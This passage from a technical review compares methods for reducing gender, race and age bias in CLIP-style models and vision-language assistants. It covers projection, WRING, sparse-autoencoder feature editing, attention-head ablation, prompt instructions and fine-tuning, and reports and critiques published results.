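| Race, FairFace | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.553 | 0.772 | 0.744 | 0.462 |
| Race, UTKFace | 0.451 | 0.525 | 0.371 | 0.437 | 0.484 | 0.367 |

BEND-VLM had the lowest skew in all ten comparisons. With ViT-B/16 on FairFace, the over-represented gender exceeded its expected share by 8%, down from 40%. Race remained far from balanced. The most over-represented group fell only from 2.2 to 1.7 times its expected share.

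The comparison favours BEND-VLM, which had labelled images from the same collection as the test, while the fixed projection had no images. But BEND-VLM also reduced gender skew with reference images from a different collection. For CelebA searches such as "a photo of a celebrity with blond hair", skew in ViT-B/16 fell from 0.377 to 0.220 with reference images from FairFace, and to 0.191 with reference images from CelebA.

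Gerych and colleagues also tested the text and image parts of the method separately on these hair-color searches. AUC here is the probability that a photograph with the right hair color scores higher than one without it, reported for the gender with the lower AUC. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Correction, ViT-B/16 | Gender MaxSkew | Worst-group AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.377 | 0.701 |
| Fixed projection | 0.252 | 0.775 |
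| BEND-VLM, text part only | 0.299 | 0.772 |
| BEND-VLM, image part only | 0.256 | 0.700 |
| BEND-VLM, both parts | 0.191 | 0.772 |

The text directions fitted to each query did no better than the fixed ones on either measure, and the result was the same with ViT-L/14. The labeled photographs seem to account for most of BEND-VLM's advantage, so these results only weakly support the idea that motivated the method. However, the test used only four hair colors, and the gender direction may hardly change between them. Occupations would test the idea better. The released version of Berg and colleagues' learned tokens had a skew of 0.228 in this test but an AUC of 0.507, so the tokens had almost eliminated the model's ability to recognise hair color in the worse group.

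BEND-VLM did not always help. On FLAVA, it raised gender MaxSkew for the hair-color searches from 0.164 to 0.213. When the researchers applied it to a captioning model and inspected 20 harmful captions by hand, 6 became less harmful, 3 became more harmful and 11 stayed about the same. In an automated test on 1,600 portraits, captions became less negative for all seven racial groups. But the researchers had picked portraits whose original captions contained words like "murder" or "prison", so almost any change would have made the average caption milder.

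### A gender correction that raised racial skew

Gerych and colleagues then corrected FairFace searches for gender and measured race. MaxSkew for race rose from 0.606 to 0.826 with the fixed projection and to 0.837 with BEND-VLM. With only the image part of BEND-VLM it was 0.594, so they blame the projection in the text part. (The paper prints these numbers as KL divergence and gives much smaller ones as MaxSkew. The columns must be the wrong way round, because KL divergence is a weighted average of the logarithms of which MaxSkew is the largest.)

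These searches also named hair colors, and hair color differs between racial groups. On CelebA, the text part improved hair-color recognition, but the image part alone did not. If the same happened on FairFace, the corrected search for blond hair would have found more blond people, and therefore more White people, without any increase in racial bias. Better hair-color recognition may explain some of the rise.

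### Why deleting one concept can strengthen another

A partly different team, Gerych, Parent and colleagues (2026), in *WRING Out the Bias*, gave a general explanation that doesn't depend on hair color. They define a query's bias between two groups as the difference between its cosine similarities to them. Suppose that a query *v* has length 1 and that projection deletes a part *p* of length *s*. For two groups of some other concept, with directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ of length 1, the bias becomes

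$$\frac{(v\cdot d_1-v\cdot d_2)-(p\cdot d_1-p\cdot d_2)}{\sqrt{1-s^2}}$$

The denominator is the length of what remains of the query. It is less than 1, so dividing by it enlarges any remaining bias. The second bracket is the deleted part's contribution, which can raise or lower the result. If the other concept is perpendicular to everything deleted, this bracket is 0 and the bias for that concept always grows. For the earlier "blond hair" description, projection removes at least 72% of the squared length, so the multiplier is at least 1.9.

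In a small example, the first coordinate separates men from women, the second is what the male and female prompts have in common, and the third separates two racial groups. "Male" is at (0.6, 0.8, 0), "female" is at (−0.6, 0.8, 0), and the query is at (0.48, 0.64, 0.60).

| Correction | Query after rescaling | Gap between "male" and "female" | Racial lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.48, 0.64, 0.60) | 0.576 | 0.60 |
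| Project out both prompts | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1.00 |
| Remove only their difference | (0, 0.73, 0.68) | 0 | 0.68 |
| WRING | (0, 0.80, 0.60) | 0 | 0.60 |

Most of the damage comes from deleting what the two prompts share, which is the part that Lian and colleagues' method keeps.

The formula describes similarities, but a search depends on the order of the images, which stays the same when every image's score is multiplied by 1.9. (In classification the multiplier does matter, because each class description has its own.) The ranking changes because gender no longer contributes to the scores, so whatever remains has more influence on the order. In the example, the projected query ranks images by race alone, while the WRING query also takes the shared content into account. But if every image in the collection is a similar portrait, with the same second coordinate, the WRING query will also rank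 them by race alone.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, proves a related result for simple trained classifiers. A classifier can label an image correctly because one misleading cue offsets another, so removing the first cue causes an error. In Alavi's model, individual groups can lose accuracy this way, but accuracy on the worst group never falls. Researchers call such effects the Whac-A-Mole dilemma.

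Correcting one bias can also reduce others. The tokens that Berg and colleagues trained to reduce gender bias also lowered racial skew, and *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that correcting "nurse" for gender in an image generator also made the pictures more diverse in ethnicity and age.

### How WRING replaces what projection deletes

WRING stands for Weighted Rotational Debiasing. It deletes the same part of the query as projection does, then fills the gap with a neutral vector of equal length. If *P* is the matrix that extracts the part of an embedding within the treated concept, the corrected query is

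$$v_{\text{WRING}}=v-Pv+\lVert Pv\rVert\,w$$

The vector *w* has length 1, lies within the treated concept and is equally similar to every group's direction. It equals $A(A^{T}A)^{-1}\mathbf{1}$ rescaled to length 1, where the columns of *A* are the group directions and **1** is a vector of ones. The query keeps its length, so its similarity to anything perpendicular to the treated concept doesn't change. Each query turns by its own angle, since turning all embeddings together would leave every similarity, and so every bias, unchanged.

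Earlier work on word embeddings also sought a less disruptive alternative to deletion. *OSCaR* (2020) makes the directions of two concepts perpendicular to each other while changing the rest of the space as little as possible, but it requires users to name both concepts. WRING requires only the concept to correct, a list of its groups and a direction for each group, from prompts or labeled images, so users don't have to list the other biases. Its exact guarantee covers only concepts perpendicular to the corrected one. In the face and dog collections that Gerych and colleagues used, the directions of different concepts were nearly perpendicular, with an average similarity of at most 0.03. For clothing photographs labeled by season, color and gender, the average similarity reached 0.23.

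### WRING on gender and race

The researchers tested three versions of CLIP with words about appearance, behaviour and media portrayal, such as "elegant", "bossy" and "exotic". They measured bias as the largest difference, in percentage points, between a group's share of the top results and its share of the collection. The table shows the results they obtained with group directions from labeled images, averaged over models and query types. The last two columns show how much bias rose or fell in the uncorrected attribute.

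| Collection and treated attribute | Treated bias, original | After projection | After WRING | Untreated shift, projection | Untreated shift, WRING |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace, gender or race | 8.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| CelebA, gender | 20.7 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| CelebA, race | 7.1 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 12.9 | 0.9 |

WRING reduced the treated bias about as much as projection did and disturbed the other attribute far less. SFID, which overwrites coordinates, reduced the treated bias on FairFace only from 8.1 to 7.4 points.

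The shifts are given without a sign, so most of them could be either increases or decreases in bias, but two must be increases. When projection removed race from CelebA searches for behaviour words, gender bias moved by about 21 points in both ViT-L/14 and ViT-B/32. It started at 17.7 and 16.6 points, too low to fall that far, so it must have risen to about 38 in both models. However, the race labels in this test are not very reliable, because CelebA has none and the researchers used CLIP to sort the faces into "white" and "black".

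The source of the directions mattered more than the choice between projection and rotation. When the directions came from text prompts, neither method worked reliably. Treated bias fell slightly in one model, from 0.167 to about 0.15, and rose in the other two. Untreated bias hardly changed, so the increase that WRING prevents appeared only with image-based directions, the same ones that reduced the treated bias.

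Classification results were less favourable to WRING. On CelebA's hair-colour task, correcting for gender with WRING raised worst-group accuracy from 72.8% to 80.6%, compared with 78.9% for projection. But the accuracy gap between skin tones, which the correction did not target, grew from 5.3 to 8.9 points with WRING and to 6.4 with projection. The age gap grew from 1.6 to 4.1 points with WRING and to 5.1 with projection. FairerCLIP, which needs labels and training, raised worst-group accuracy to 84.8% when correcting for gender, but widened the gaps for age, skin tone and nose shape to about 13 points each.

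### WRING on dog breeds, backgrounds and clothing

The paper opens with an example about dogs, in which removing the background makes a model rely more on breed. The matching experiment used images of four breeds against backgrounds such as snow and desert, with queries such as "protecting a child". Averaged over all tests, projection cut the treated bias from 22.6 to 5.1 points and WRING cut it to 5.9. Bias in the untreated concept changed by 3.7 points with projection and 1.5 with WRING. The largest change with WRING was 4.8 points, in breed bias for the "dangerous" queries after a background correction, so WRING protected the untreated concept less well on dogs than on faces.

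The only averages that show whether bias rose or fell also include the dog images. On average, projection raised untreated bias by 27% in ViT-L/14, 21% in ViT-B/32 and 5% in the OpenCLIP version, while WRING changed it by less than 2% in each. These averages support the claim that projection tends to strengthen other biases. They don't show how much it strengthens gender or racial bias, because they give the dogs the same weight as FairFace and CelebA, and projection's effects varied widely from test to test.

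Gerych and colleagues report search accuracy instead of bias scores for the clothing photographs, where concepts overlap most. They conclude that WRING consistently maintained accuracy. With image-based directions, accuracy mostly held steady, although OpenCLIP's accuracy for "topwear" fell from 81% to 63% after a color correction. With text-based directions, a season correction lowered ViT-B/32's accuracy on the same search from 44% to 14%.

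All of these tests used models that compare an image with a text. In MIT News' *Solving the "Whac-a-mole dilemma"* (2026), Gerych says the next step is to apply WRING to generative language models.

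## Switching off internal features linked to gender, race and age

The corrections described so far treat gender or race as a set of directions or coordinates in an embedding. Some recent methods instead find small components inside the model that respond to something a person can name, such as a woman's face, and switch them off. These methods are meant to remove less unrelated information and show users what the correction changes.

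### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that converts a list of numbers into a much longer list in which nearly all entries are zero, then reconstructs the original from it. Each entry in the longer list is called a unit. Because only a few units can be active at once, training tends to make each one respond to a recurring pattern.

An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, used this technique in a method called DeBiasLens. They attach the autoencoder to the last layer of an encoder. If *v* is the list of activations there, the units *z* and the reconstruction $\hat v$ are

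$$z=\sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{T}(v-b_1)\big),\qquad \hat v=W_{\text{dec}}^{T}z+b_2$$

Training adjusts the weights *W* and constants *b* to bring $\hat v$ close to *v*, while σ and a penalty keep most units at zero. The main experiments use eight times as many units as activations, and about 20 units are active for each image. Training uses FairFace portraits for the image encoder and COCO captions for the text encoder. It needs no gender, race or age labels and takes about an hour and a half on one graphics processor.

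The next step, finding the units to switch off, requires labels. For each group, such as women, the method lists the units active on at least 90% of that group's images. It removes any unit that also passes this test for another group, then picks the remaining unit with the highest average activation. A unit active on 91% of images of women and 89% of images of men would still count as specific to women, so the rule is looser than An and colleagues' description of these units as active for almost everyone in one group but not in any other.

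When the model runs, DeBiasLens sets the chosen units to zero, reconstructs the activations and mixes them with the originals:

$$v'=\alpha\hat v+(1-\alpha)v$$

The researchers mostly use α = 0.6, so 40% of the original signal remains, including any gender information in it. The reconstruction is also imperfect, so using it changes the activations even if no unit is switched off.

### Which units reduce which skew

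An and colleagues switched off different sets of units in the image encoder of CLIP's ViT-B/16 and searched FairFace with neutral queries. The table shows the change in MaxSkew, multiplied by 100. The last row is a control in which they switched off random units.

| Units switched off | Gender skew | Age skew | Race skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | −8.0 | −5.6 | −1.3 |
| Age | −8.1 | −18.0 | −3.1 |
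| Race | −7.9 | −6.3 | −6.4 |
| Age and race | −11.2 | −19.5 | −11.7 |
| All three | −11.4 | −19.5 | −12.0 |
| Random | −7.8 | −5.4 | −1.2 |

(The paper prints the changes as percentages, but they match differences between its MaxSkew scores. The uncorrected scores were 0.219 for gender, 1.012 for age and 0.622 for race.)

The race and age units have fairly specific effects. Compared with switching off random units, switching off the race units lowered race skew by a further 5.2 points and gender skew by only a further 0.1, while switching off the age units lowered age skew by a further 12.6 points. Switching off the race units lowered gender skew by more than race skew overall, especially in relative terms (36% against 10%), but switching off random units lowered gender skew by almost as much.

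Switching off the gender units, however, lowered gender skew by only 0.2 points more than switching off random units, so nearly all of the reduction came from passing the activations through the autoencoder. The combined results fit this explanation. Switching off the age and race units together lowered gender skew by 11.2 points, and adding the gender units lowered it by only another 0.2.

An and colleagues attribute the effect of age units on gender to a real overlap between the two attributes. Of 25 age units, 40% responded mainly to one gender, and FairFace's test images have uneven numbers of men and women in some age groups. At full strength (α = 1), age units lowered gender skew somewhat more than random units did (to 0.092 instead of 0.106). They left race skew at 0.630, compared with 0.576 for random units, so their effects were less specific at this strength.

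The autoencoder may lower gender skew by blurring the image embeddings, much as Berg and colleagues' learned tokens may have blurred the queries. Accuracy on ImageNette, a set of ten easily recognised classes, fell from 99.5% to 97.5% at α = 0.6, a fivefold increase in errors, and to 59.1% at α = 1.

Gender also remained easy to read from the activations. According to the supplement to *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, a linear probe identified it with 95.9% accuracy before correction, 95.2% at α = 0.6 and 92.7% at α = 1. Even at α = 1, a single direction therefore separated the groups most of the time, although the researchers argue that none can do so consistently after reconstruction because different images activate different units.

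Correcting the text encoder worked better than correcting the image encoder for ViT-B/16. It lowered gender MaxSkew for queries with adjectives from 0.219 to 0.071, compared with 0.142 for the image encoder, and had almost no effect on age or race skew. In a larger version of CLIP, correcting the image encoder worked better, and correcting the text encoder raised the skew for queries about activities from 0.232 to 0.269. Correcting both encoders often did worse than correcting the better one alone.

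### Effects on assistants

DeBiasLens can also correct the image information that an assistant's language model receives. In an example from An and colleagues, InternVL2 has to say whether "accountant" would be a better fit for the person in a photograph, which a face gives no basis for judging. With the correction, "unsure" rose from 31.3% to 63.2% and "no" fell from 68.3% to 36.0%, while "yes" stayed below 1%.

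A more cautious model can still treat men and women differently, so the researchers also counted the prompts for which the probability of "yes" differed significantly between photographs of men and women. The share of such prompts fell by 40% to 50% in InternVL2. In LLaVA-1.5 it fell from 62% to 50%, with a much smaller drop for occupations (35% to 32.5%) than for personality traits (70% to 55%).

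LLaVA kept most of its general ability. On MME, a broad test of image understanding, its perception score fell from 1,205 to 1,188 and its reasoning score rose from 235 to 266. InternVL2 lost more, with its perception score falling by 2% and its reasoning score by 11%, from 537 to 478. At α = 1, its reasoning score fell by 25%. Pushing the units to negative values instead of zero cut the model's perception score from 1,647 to 524 even at α = 0.2.

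Switching off gender units also improved InternVL2's accuracy on SBBench, a test in which the right answer to many questions is that the picture does not provide enough information. Accuracy rose from 83.8% to 86.7% on questions about gender and from 43.1% to 47.5% on questions about age. But switching off age units instead gave almost the same scores (86.6% and 47.5%). The correction may therefore work partly by giving the model a less detailed picture, which would make it less sure of its answers. A comparison with random units, like the one for CLIP, would help to test this.

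### Reweighting the features of a query

Guimard, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *SEM*, apply a sparse autoencoder to CLIP's finished text embeddings. SEM stands for Sparse Embedding Modulation. They trained the autoencoder on 8.5 million general image captions, and it has 16,384 units. Instead of zeroing a few units, SEM adjusts every unit according to two scores between 0 and 1:

- **Relevance,** *c*, is the share of 328 varied neutral prompts for which the unit is less active than it is for the query.
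- **Bias,** *b*, is high if prompts about one group, such as "a portrait of a man", activate the unit more than both the neutral prompts and prompts about other groups do.

If *h* is the unit's activation for the query and *m* its median activation for the neutral prompts, the new activation is

$$h'=Mh+(1-M)m,\qquad M=(1+c-b)^2$$

A unit with *c* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.9 has *M* = 0.36, so it keeps 36% of its own activation and takes the rest from the neutral value. A unit that is more relevant than biased has *M* above 1, which amplifies it.

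The method depends on the autoencoder separating occupation from gender and race better than CLIP does. To test this, Guimard and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise professions in text, then tried to predict gender and race from its output scores alone. With ViT-B/16, they predicted gender correctly 92.3% of the time when the classifier used CLIP's embeddings and 80.0% of the time when it used the autoencoder's units. For race, divided into seven groups, accuracy fell from 95.7% to 75.5%. The autoencoder's units separate these concepts better, but gender and race can still often be predicted from the profession scores.

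The table shows MaxSkew in the top 500 FairFace results for stereotype queries such as "a photo of a criminal". Two of the versions use no prompts about gender or race. They replace the query with the median of several paraphrases that a language model wrote.

| Correction | Gender, ViT-B/16 | Gender, ViT-L/14 | Race, ViT-B/16 | Race, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.346 | 0.326 | 0.795 | 0.798 |
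| Fixed projection | 0.521 | 0.164 | 0.818 | 0.783 |
| SEM with group prompts | 0.277 | 0.298 | 0.749 | 0.706 |
| SEM with paraphrases only | 0.268 | 0.328 | 0.691 | 0.624 |
| Paraphrases, no reweighting | 0.243 | 0.288 | 0.659 | 0.573 |
| BEND-VLM | 0.105 | 0.080 | 0.494 | 0.577 |
| BEND-VLM and SEM | 0.092 | 0.087 | 0.436 | 0.436 |

SEM with group prompts modestly lowered all four scores. The paraphrase-only version lowered race skew further without information about which groups to protect, and it did better still with reweighting turned off. As with the gender units in DeBiasLens, much of the improvement in search came from something other than editing the right features, here averaging paraphrases and reconstructing the result. Combining SEM with BEND-VLM, which uses labeled photographs, gave the lowest race skew.

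Reweighting was more useful for classification. On CelebA's hair-color task, SEM with group prompts raised worst-group accuracy from 61.2% to 70.9% in ViT-B/16 and from 78.0% to 82.4% in ViT-L/14. The paraphrase-only version lowered worst-group accuracy in ViT-L/14 from 78.0% to 74.4%, and to 64.0% without reweighting. Guimard and colleagues did not test age.

### Correcting single attention heads

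Researchers can examine some components of CLIP's image encoder without training an autoencoder. In the transformer version, each layer has several attention heads, which collect information from different patches of the image. The final embedding is the sum of contributions from these heads and other parts of the network, so researchers can calculate how much each head moves the image's embedding towards "doctor" or "nurse".

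*Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) introduces Locate-Then-Correct, a method for finding and correcting the attention heads that cause stereotyped mistakes. Among images that contradict a stereotype, it compares those that CLIP classifies wrongly with those it classifies correctly. It treats heads that matter more in the wrong answers as the likely cause and replaces each one's output with its average over all images, so the head no longer responds to the particular image. For classification, it also strengthens the heads that contribute most to correct answers.

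The researchers chose the heads using 25 occupations and tested the correction on 152 others, with generated pictures of men and women in each job. With ViT-B/16, the average accuracy gap between men and women fell from 16.3 to 9.4 points. In the ten most biased occupations it fell from 74.0 to 10.0. The calibrated projection of Chuang and colleagues reduced the average gap almost as much, to 10.2 points, but left a gap of 36.2 points in the ten most biased occupations.

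Yeo and colleagues then averaged out the same heads in searches of FairFace, without further tuning. Gender MaxSkew fell from 0.313 to 0.168 in ViT-B/16. It fell less in the two larger models, from 0.301 to 0.262 in ViT-L/14 and from 0.133 to 0.120 in ViT-H/14.

In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) identified four gender-related attention heads among the 384 in a version of ViT-L/14. They then tested the model on 42 occupations in FACET, using Cramér's V to measure the association between gender and predicted occupation on a scale of 0 to 1. Averaging out the four heads lowered this association from 0.381 to 0.362 and raised accuracy slightly, from 64.3% to 64.7%. Averaging out random heads from the same layers left the association at 0.381.

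One head in the last layer produced most of the effect on doctors. Averaging out that head alone raised the share of female doctors the model labeled as doctors from 13.4% to 26.3%. Averaging out all four heads raised it to 29.6%, but the model still labeled 55.3% of female doctors as nurses, and its accuracy for actual nurses fell by 5.4 points. Yasser and colleagues therefore present the technique as a way to diagnose bias, not to remove it.

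They also selected the heads by trying up to 2,400 combinations of thresholds and keeping the one that reduced bias most on the test images without lowering accuracy. The random heads were not chosen this way, so the comparison favours the selected ones. Still, the reduction was more than nine times the standard deviation among random sets, so the search is unlikely to explain all of the reduction.

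Switching off three selected heads lowered the age association only from 0.224 to 0.222. This is nearly the opposite of the DeBiasLens result, where age units had a large specific effect and gender units had almost none. The experiments used different models, images and components. An attribute that is spread over many heads could still be concentrated in a few autoencoder units.

If switching off a single head has no effect, that is also weak evidence that the head is irrelevant. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a head in a chest X-ray model that directed about a third of its attention to written annotations on many images. Switching it off had no measurable effect on the model's output, perhaps because other heads carried the same information. Removing heads that do matter can reduce performance, since Madasu, Lal and Howard found in *Pruning the Paradox*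 that CLIP's most informative heads improve its performance and amplify its bias.

### How interpretable the features are

The images that activate a unit most are part of the evidence for calling it a "gender unit". An and colleagues show that the top images for units found with FairFace mostly share one gender, race or age group. With CelebA, a unit for women also responded to a hairstyle. Their slides list six captions that activate a unit found with COCO captions. All six mention a ball, and five mention a man or a boy. Switching off such a unit could remove information about sport as well as gender.

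Switching units off is a stronger test of their labels than looking at example images. The comparison with random units supports the age and race labels that An and colleagues gave the image units, but not the gender labels, even though the example images for gender look just as convincing.

Choosing features by their apparent meaning can also fail. *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that selecting units by their CLIP similarity score did not identify the relevant ones. It also found that projecting out the directions that activate the chosen units reduced imbalance more than the usual method of zeroing the units and reconstructing the embedding, by a factor of 1.3 on FairFace and 1.7 on CelebA.

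Yeo and colleagues checked what the attention heads they identified encode by measuring which words in a caption and which parts of a picture influenced them. In a test on birds, they could distinguish heads that recognise the background from heads that link the background to a species. For gender, the same heads did both, so averaging them out may also weaken CLIP's ability to tell men from women when a query asks for it.

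The images used to train the autoencoder and choose its units also affect the result. An and colleagues compared FairFace with synthetic pictures they made from SBBench, either cropped to the face or with the background included. The table shows InternVL2's accuracy on SBBench questions about gender and age, in percent.

| Autoencoder trained on | Units chosen with | Gender units off: gender / age questions | Age units off: gender / age questions |
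|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 83.8 / 43.1 | 83.8 / 43.1 |
| FairFace | FairFace | 86.7 / 47.5 | 86.6 / 47.5 |
| FairFace | Synthetic, cropped | 86.5 / 47.2 | 84.7 / 44.8 |
| FairFace | Synthetic, with background | 86.3 / 47.2 | 84.6 / 45.6 |
| Synthetic, cropped | Synthetic, cropped | 84.7 / 45.6 | 84.5 / 44.1 |
| Synthetic, with background | Synthetic, with background | 84.3 / 44.6 | 84.8 / 45.3 |

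For gender units, the choice of probing images made little difference as long as the autoencoder had learned from FairFace. For age units, replacing FairFace with synthetic probing images removed much of the improvement, and switching off gender units then helped more on age questions than switching off age units did. FairFace gave the best results even though the synthetic images resemble the test more closely. However, FairFace has tens of thousands of training images, while each synthetic set has only a few hundred per attribute, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of using real faces from the effect of using more images.

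## Written instructions to be fair

The simplest way to try to make an assistant fairer is to add a sentence to its prompt, typically one telling it not to judge people by their race, gender or age. Unlike the tokens that Berg and colleagues learned for CLIP, this instruction consists of ordinary words, so it works only if the model can interpret and follow it. In published tests, these instructions have usually had small or inconsistent effects, and some have increased bias.

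### Five instructions against offensive descriptions

Later researchers took their instructions from *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (Howard, Fraser and colleagues, 2024). This study collected more than 57 million answers, mostly from five open assistants, to questions about 171,000 synthetic pictures. The pictures come in sets, each showing the same scene with a different person in each picture. Some sets vary race and gender, while others vary race or gender together with a physical trait (skinny, obese, young, old or tattooed).

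A classifier rated how offensive each answer was, from 0 to 1, and each set's score was its highest rating minus its lowest. Among the highest-scoring race and gender sets, pictures of Black people produced the most offensive answer 40% to 50% of the time, although they made up only a sixth of each set. Answers about pictures of old or obese people used the fewest words associated with competence.

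Howard and colleagues then added five instructions, one at a time, to a request for five keywords describing the person. One instruction says that people should not be judged by race, gender, age, body type or other physical characteristics. The table shows the score exceeded by 10% of the sets that vary gender and a physical trait.

| Assistant | No instruction | Best of the five | Worst of the five |
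|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| LLaVA-Gemma | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

The same instruction worked best for InstructBLIP and both LLaVA-1.5 models, roughly halving the score. It had almost no effect on BakLLaVA and made LLaVA-Gemma worse. The sentence about race, gender and age helped BakLLaVA most but raised InstructBLIP's score. Howard and colleagues suggest that LLaVA-Gemma, the smallest of the five, may struggle to follow several instructions at once. They also found that the effects varied with the question and the attributes in the pictures.

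This comparison does not isolate gender or age, and it does not vary race. Pictures of obese people produced the most offensive answer in 60% to 80% of the highest-scoring sets, so much of the improvement may concern body size. The score also falls when an instruction makes every answer blander, even if the assistant still describes some groups less favourably than others.

### Instructions compared with retraining

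Girrbach, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)*, compared written instructions with methods that train or alter the model. They first measured gender bias in 22 open assistants with 1 billion to 34 billion parameters, using 5,000 images from four photograph collections, including FairFace and PATA. They left out pictures of children. They also used another model to filter out pictures that revealed a person's job, because differences in work clothes between men and women could have looked like gender bias in the assistants.

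The questions covered 20 personality traits, 21 work skills and 40 occupations, such as whether the person is arrogant, can work under pressure or would make a good nurse. A photograph cannot settle any of these, so the assistant could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure". The researchers recorded the probability of "yes" for every image and compared the averages for men and women with a t-test. With *n* images of each gender and a standard deviation *s* within each, the test computes

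$$t=\frac{\mu_{\text{men}}-\mu_{\text{women}}}{s\sqrt{2/n}}$$

A trait, skill or occupation counts as biased if a difference as large as the one observed would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 tests. The bias score is the share of items that meet this standard.

With 500 men and 500 women, *t* has to exceed about 3.3, so a gap of 0.21 standard deviations is enough to count as bias. If the probability of "yes" typically varies by 10 percentage points between images, that is a gap of 2.1 points. The score therefore measures how many associations a model has, but not how strong they are.

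All 22 assistants had a significant gap on more than 65% of the traits. They tended to link negative traits such as "moody" and "arrogant" with men. They linked most of the strongly gendered skills with women, except "lead" and "work under pressure". Any occupational biases followed the actual gender split in American jobs. The assistants rarely chose "unsure", averaging 9% to 31% of questions depending on the model family.

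Girrbach and colleagues then tried five remedies on five of the assistants:

- **Written instructions:** three of the sentences from Howard and colleagues, before or after the question.
- **Prompt tuning:** 20 learned vectors at the start of the prompt.
- **Pruning:** deleting the parts of the language model that matter most for the biased answers and least for MME, a general test of image understanding.
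- **Full fine-tuning:** retraining all the transformer layers of the language model.
- **LoRA:** training small matrices alongside the original weights, which the operator can switch on and off.

The researchers used half of the traits, skills and occupations for training and the other half for testing. The table shows averages over the five assistants. MMBench and SEED-Bench-2 are also general tests, and higher scores on all three are better.

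| Remedy | Biased traits | Biased skills | Biased occupations | MMBench | MME | SEED-Bench-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 48% | 56% | 0.60 | 1,774 | 0.50 |
| Written instructions | 80% | 40% | 41% | 0.53 | 1,728 | 0.48 |
| Prompt tuning | 14% | 2% | 15% | 0.24 | 762 | 0.39 |
| Pruning 10% | 54% | 40% | 33% | 0.38 | 1,474 | 0.40 |
| Pruning 50% | 42% | 28% | 31% | 0.05 | 864 | 0.13 |
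| Full fine-tuning | 38% | 18% | 29% | 0.45 | 1,470 | 0.43 |
| LoRA | 56% | 22% | 38% | 0.54 | 1,532 | 0.47 |

The researchers' conclusion that written instructions have little effect on bias holds for traits but not for occupations, where the instructions did nearly as well as LoRA (41% against 38%) and lowered the MME score much less. They lowered the MMBench score by 11%, but an operator might avoid much of this loss by adding the instructions only to questions about people.

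### Why fine-tuning had the best trade-off

Girrbach and colleagues recommend fine-tuning, with LoRA as the more cautious option. Prompt tuning removed far more of the measured bias but cut the MMBench and MME scores by more than half. Pruning 10% of the language model reduced bias about as much as LoRA did for traits and occupations, but much less for skills, and it lowered the MMBench score by 35%, compared with 10% for LoRA.

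A likely reason is that some methods can change the model more precisely than others. Twenty vectors at the start of a prompt affect the processing of everything after them. Berg and colleagues added a second loss to protect general ability, but the training objective for these vectors has no such term, so training may have found vectors that disrupt all answers. Pruning can only delete components, most of which probably serve several purposes. Fine-tuning does not explicitly protect general ability either, but it can spread small adjustments over many weights, which may affect other tasks less.

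Results differed greatly between models. Fine-tuning halved the share of biased traits in InternVL2-8B, the most capable and most biased of the five models, and almost eliminated its bias on skills and occupations. It increased bias in LLaVA-1.5-13B, the least biased model, and full fine-tuning did so more than LoRA.

### Less bias or less commitment

All the remedies except written instructions used the same loss to define bias:

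$$\mathcal{L}=\big|p(\text{yes})-0.5\big|+\big|p(\text{no})-0.5\big|$$

The loss is lowest when the model is evenly split between "yes" and "no", whoever is in the picture.

| Probability of yes / no / unsure | Loss |
|---|---|
| 100% / 0% / 0% | 1 |
| 0% / 0% / 100% | 1 |
| 33% / 33% / 33% | 0.33 |
| 50% / 50% / 0% | 0 |

The loss therefore penalises complete confidence in "unsure", the only justified answer, as heavily as complete confidence in "yes". Girrbach and colleagues chose this target because many models rarely favour "unsure" to begin with. They also wanted to avoid a shortcut in which the model lowers the probabilities of both "yes" and "no" and stops following the prompt.

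In the researchers' examples, the trained model gives all three options similar probabilities. They believe this happened because they shuffled the order of the options, so the model learned to spread its answers over the letters A, B and C, whatever each one stood for. The model's weaker preference for any one answer may also explain part of the drop on general tests, since MMBench uses multiple-choice questions and MME asks for "yes" or "no".

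However, the models' weaker commitment to their answers cannot alone explain the lower bias scores. If training had only shrunk every difference between images tenfold, the gender gap and the standard deviation would both have shrunk equally, and *t* would have stayed the same. Many items stopped being significant, so the gender gap must have shrunk relative to the other variation. The fine-tuned models did become less sensitive to gender on these questions, but they learned to answer almost at random instead of saying that the answer can't be judged from a photograph. Testing free-form descriptions would show whether the improvement extends beyond this format.

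The same formula suggests how the bias score could rise in LLaVA-1.5-13B. If training cuts a gender gap from 1 point to 0.5 and the standard deviation from 10 points to 2, *t* rises from 1.6 to 4.0 even though the gap halves, so the item now counts as biased.

### How refusals can hide bias

Newer assistants often decline questions about a person's character or job. Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, took 300 prompts from each of four bias tests and counted refusals by hand, treating "unsure" as a refusal. GPT-5 refused 97% of the questions from Girrbach and colleagues, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 98%. Three open models refused 71% to 90%.

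A model can reasonably refuse to answer when a photograph doesn't show the answer, but refusals leave few answers for measuring bias. Suppose a model is shown photographs of 500 men and 500 women and answers for only 3% of them. With about 15 answers for each gender, a gap would have to reach 1.3 standard deviations to be significant, compared with 0.21 if the model had answered every time. The model could therefore pass the test even if the answers it gave were strongly biased.

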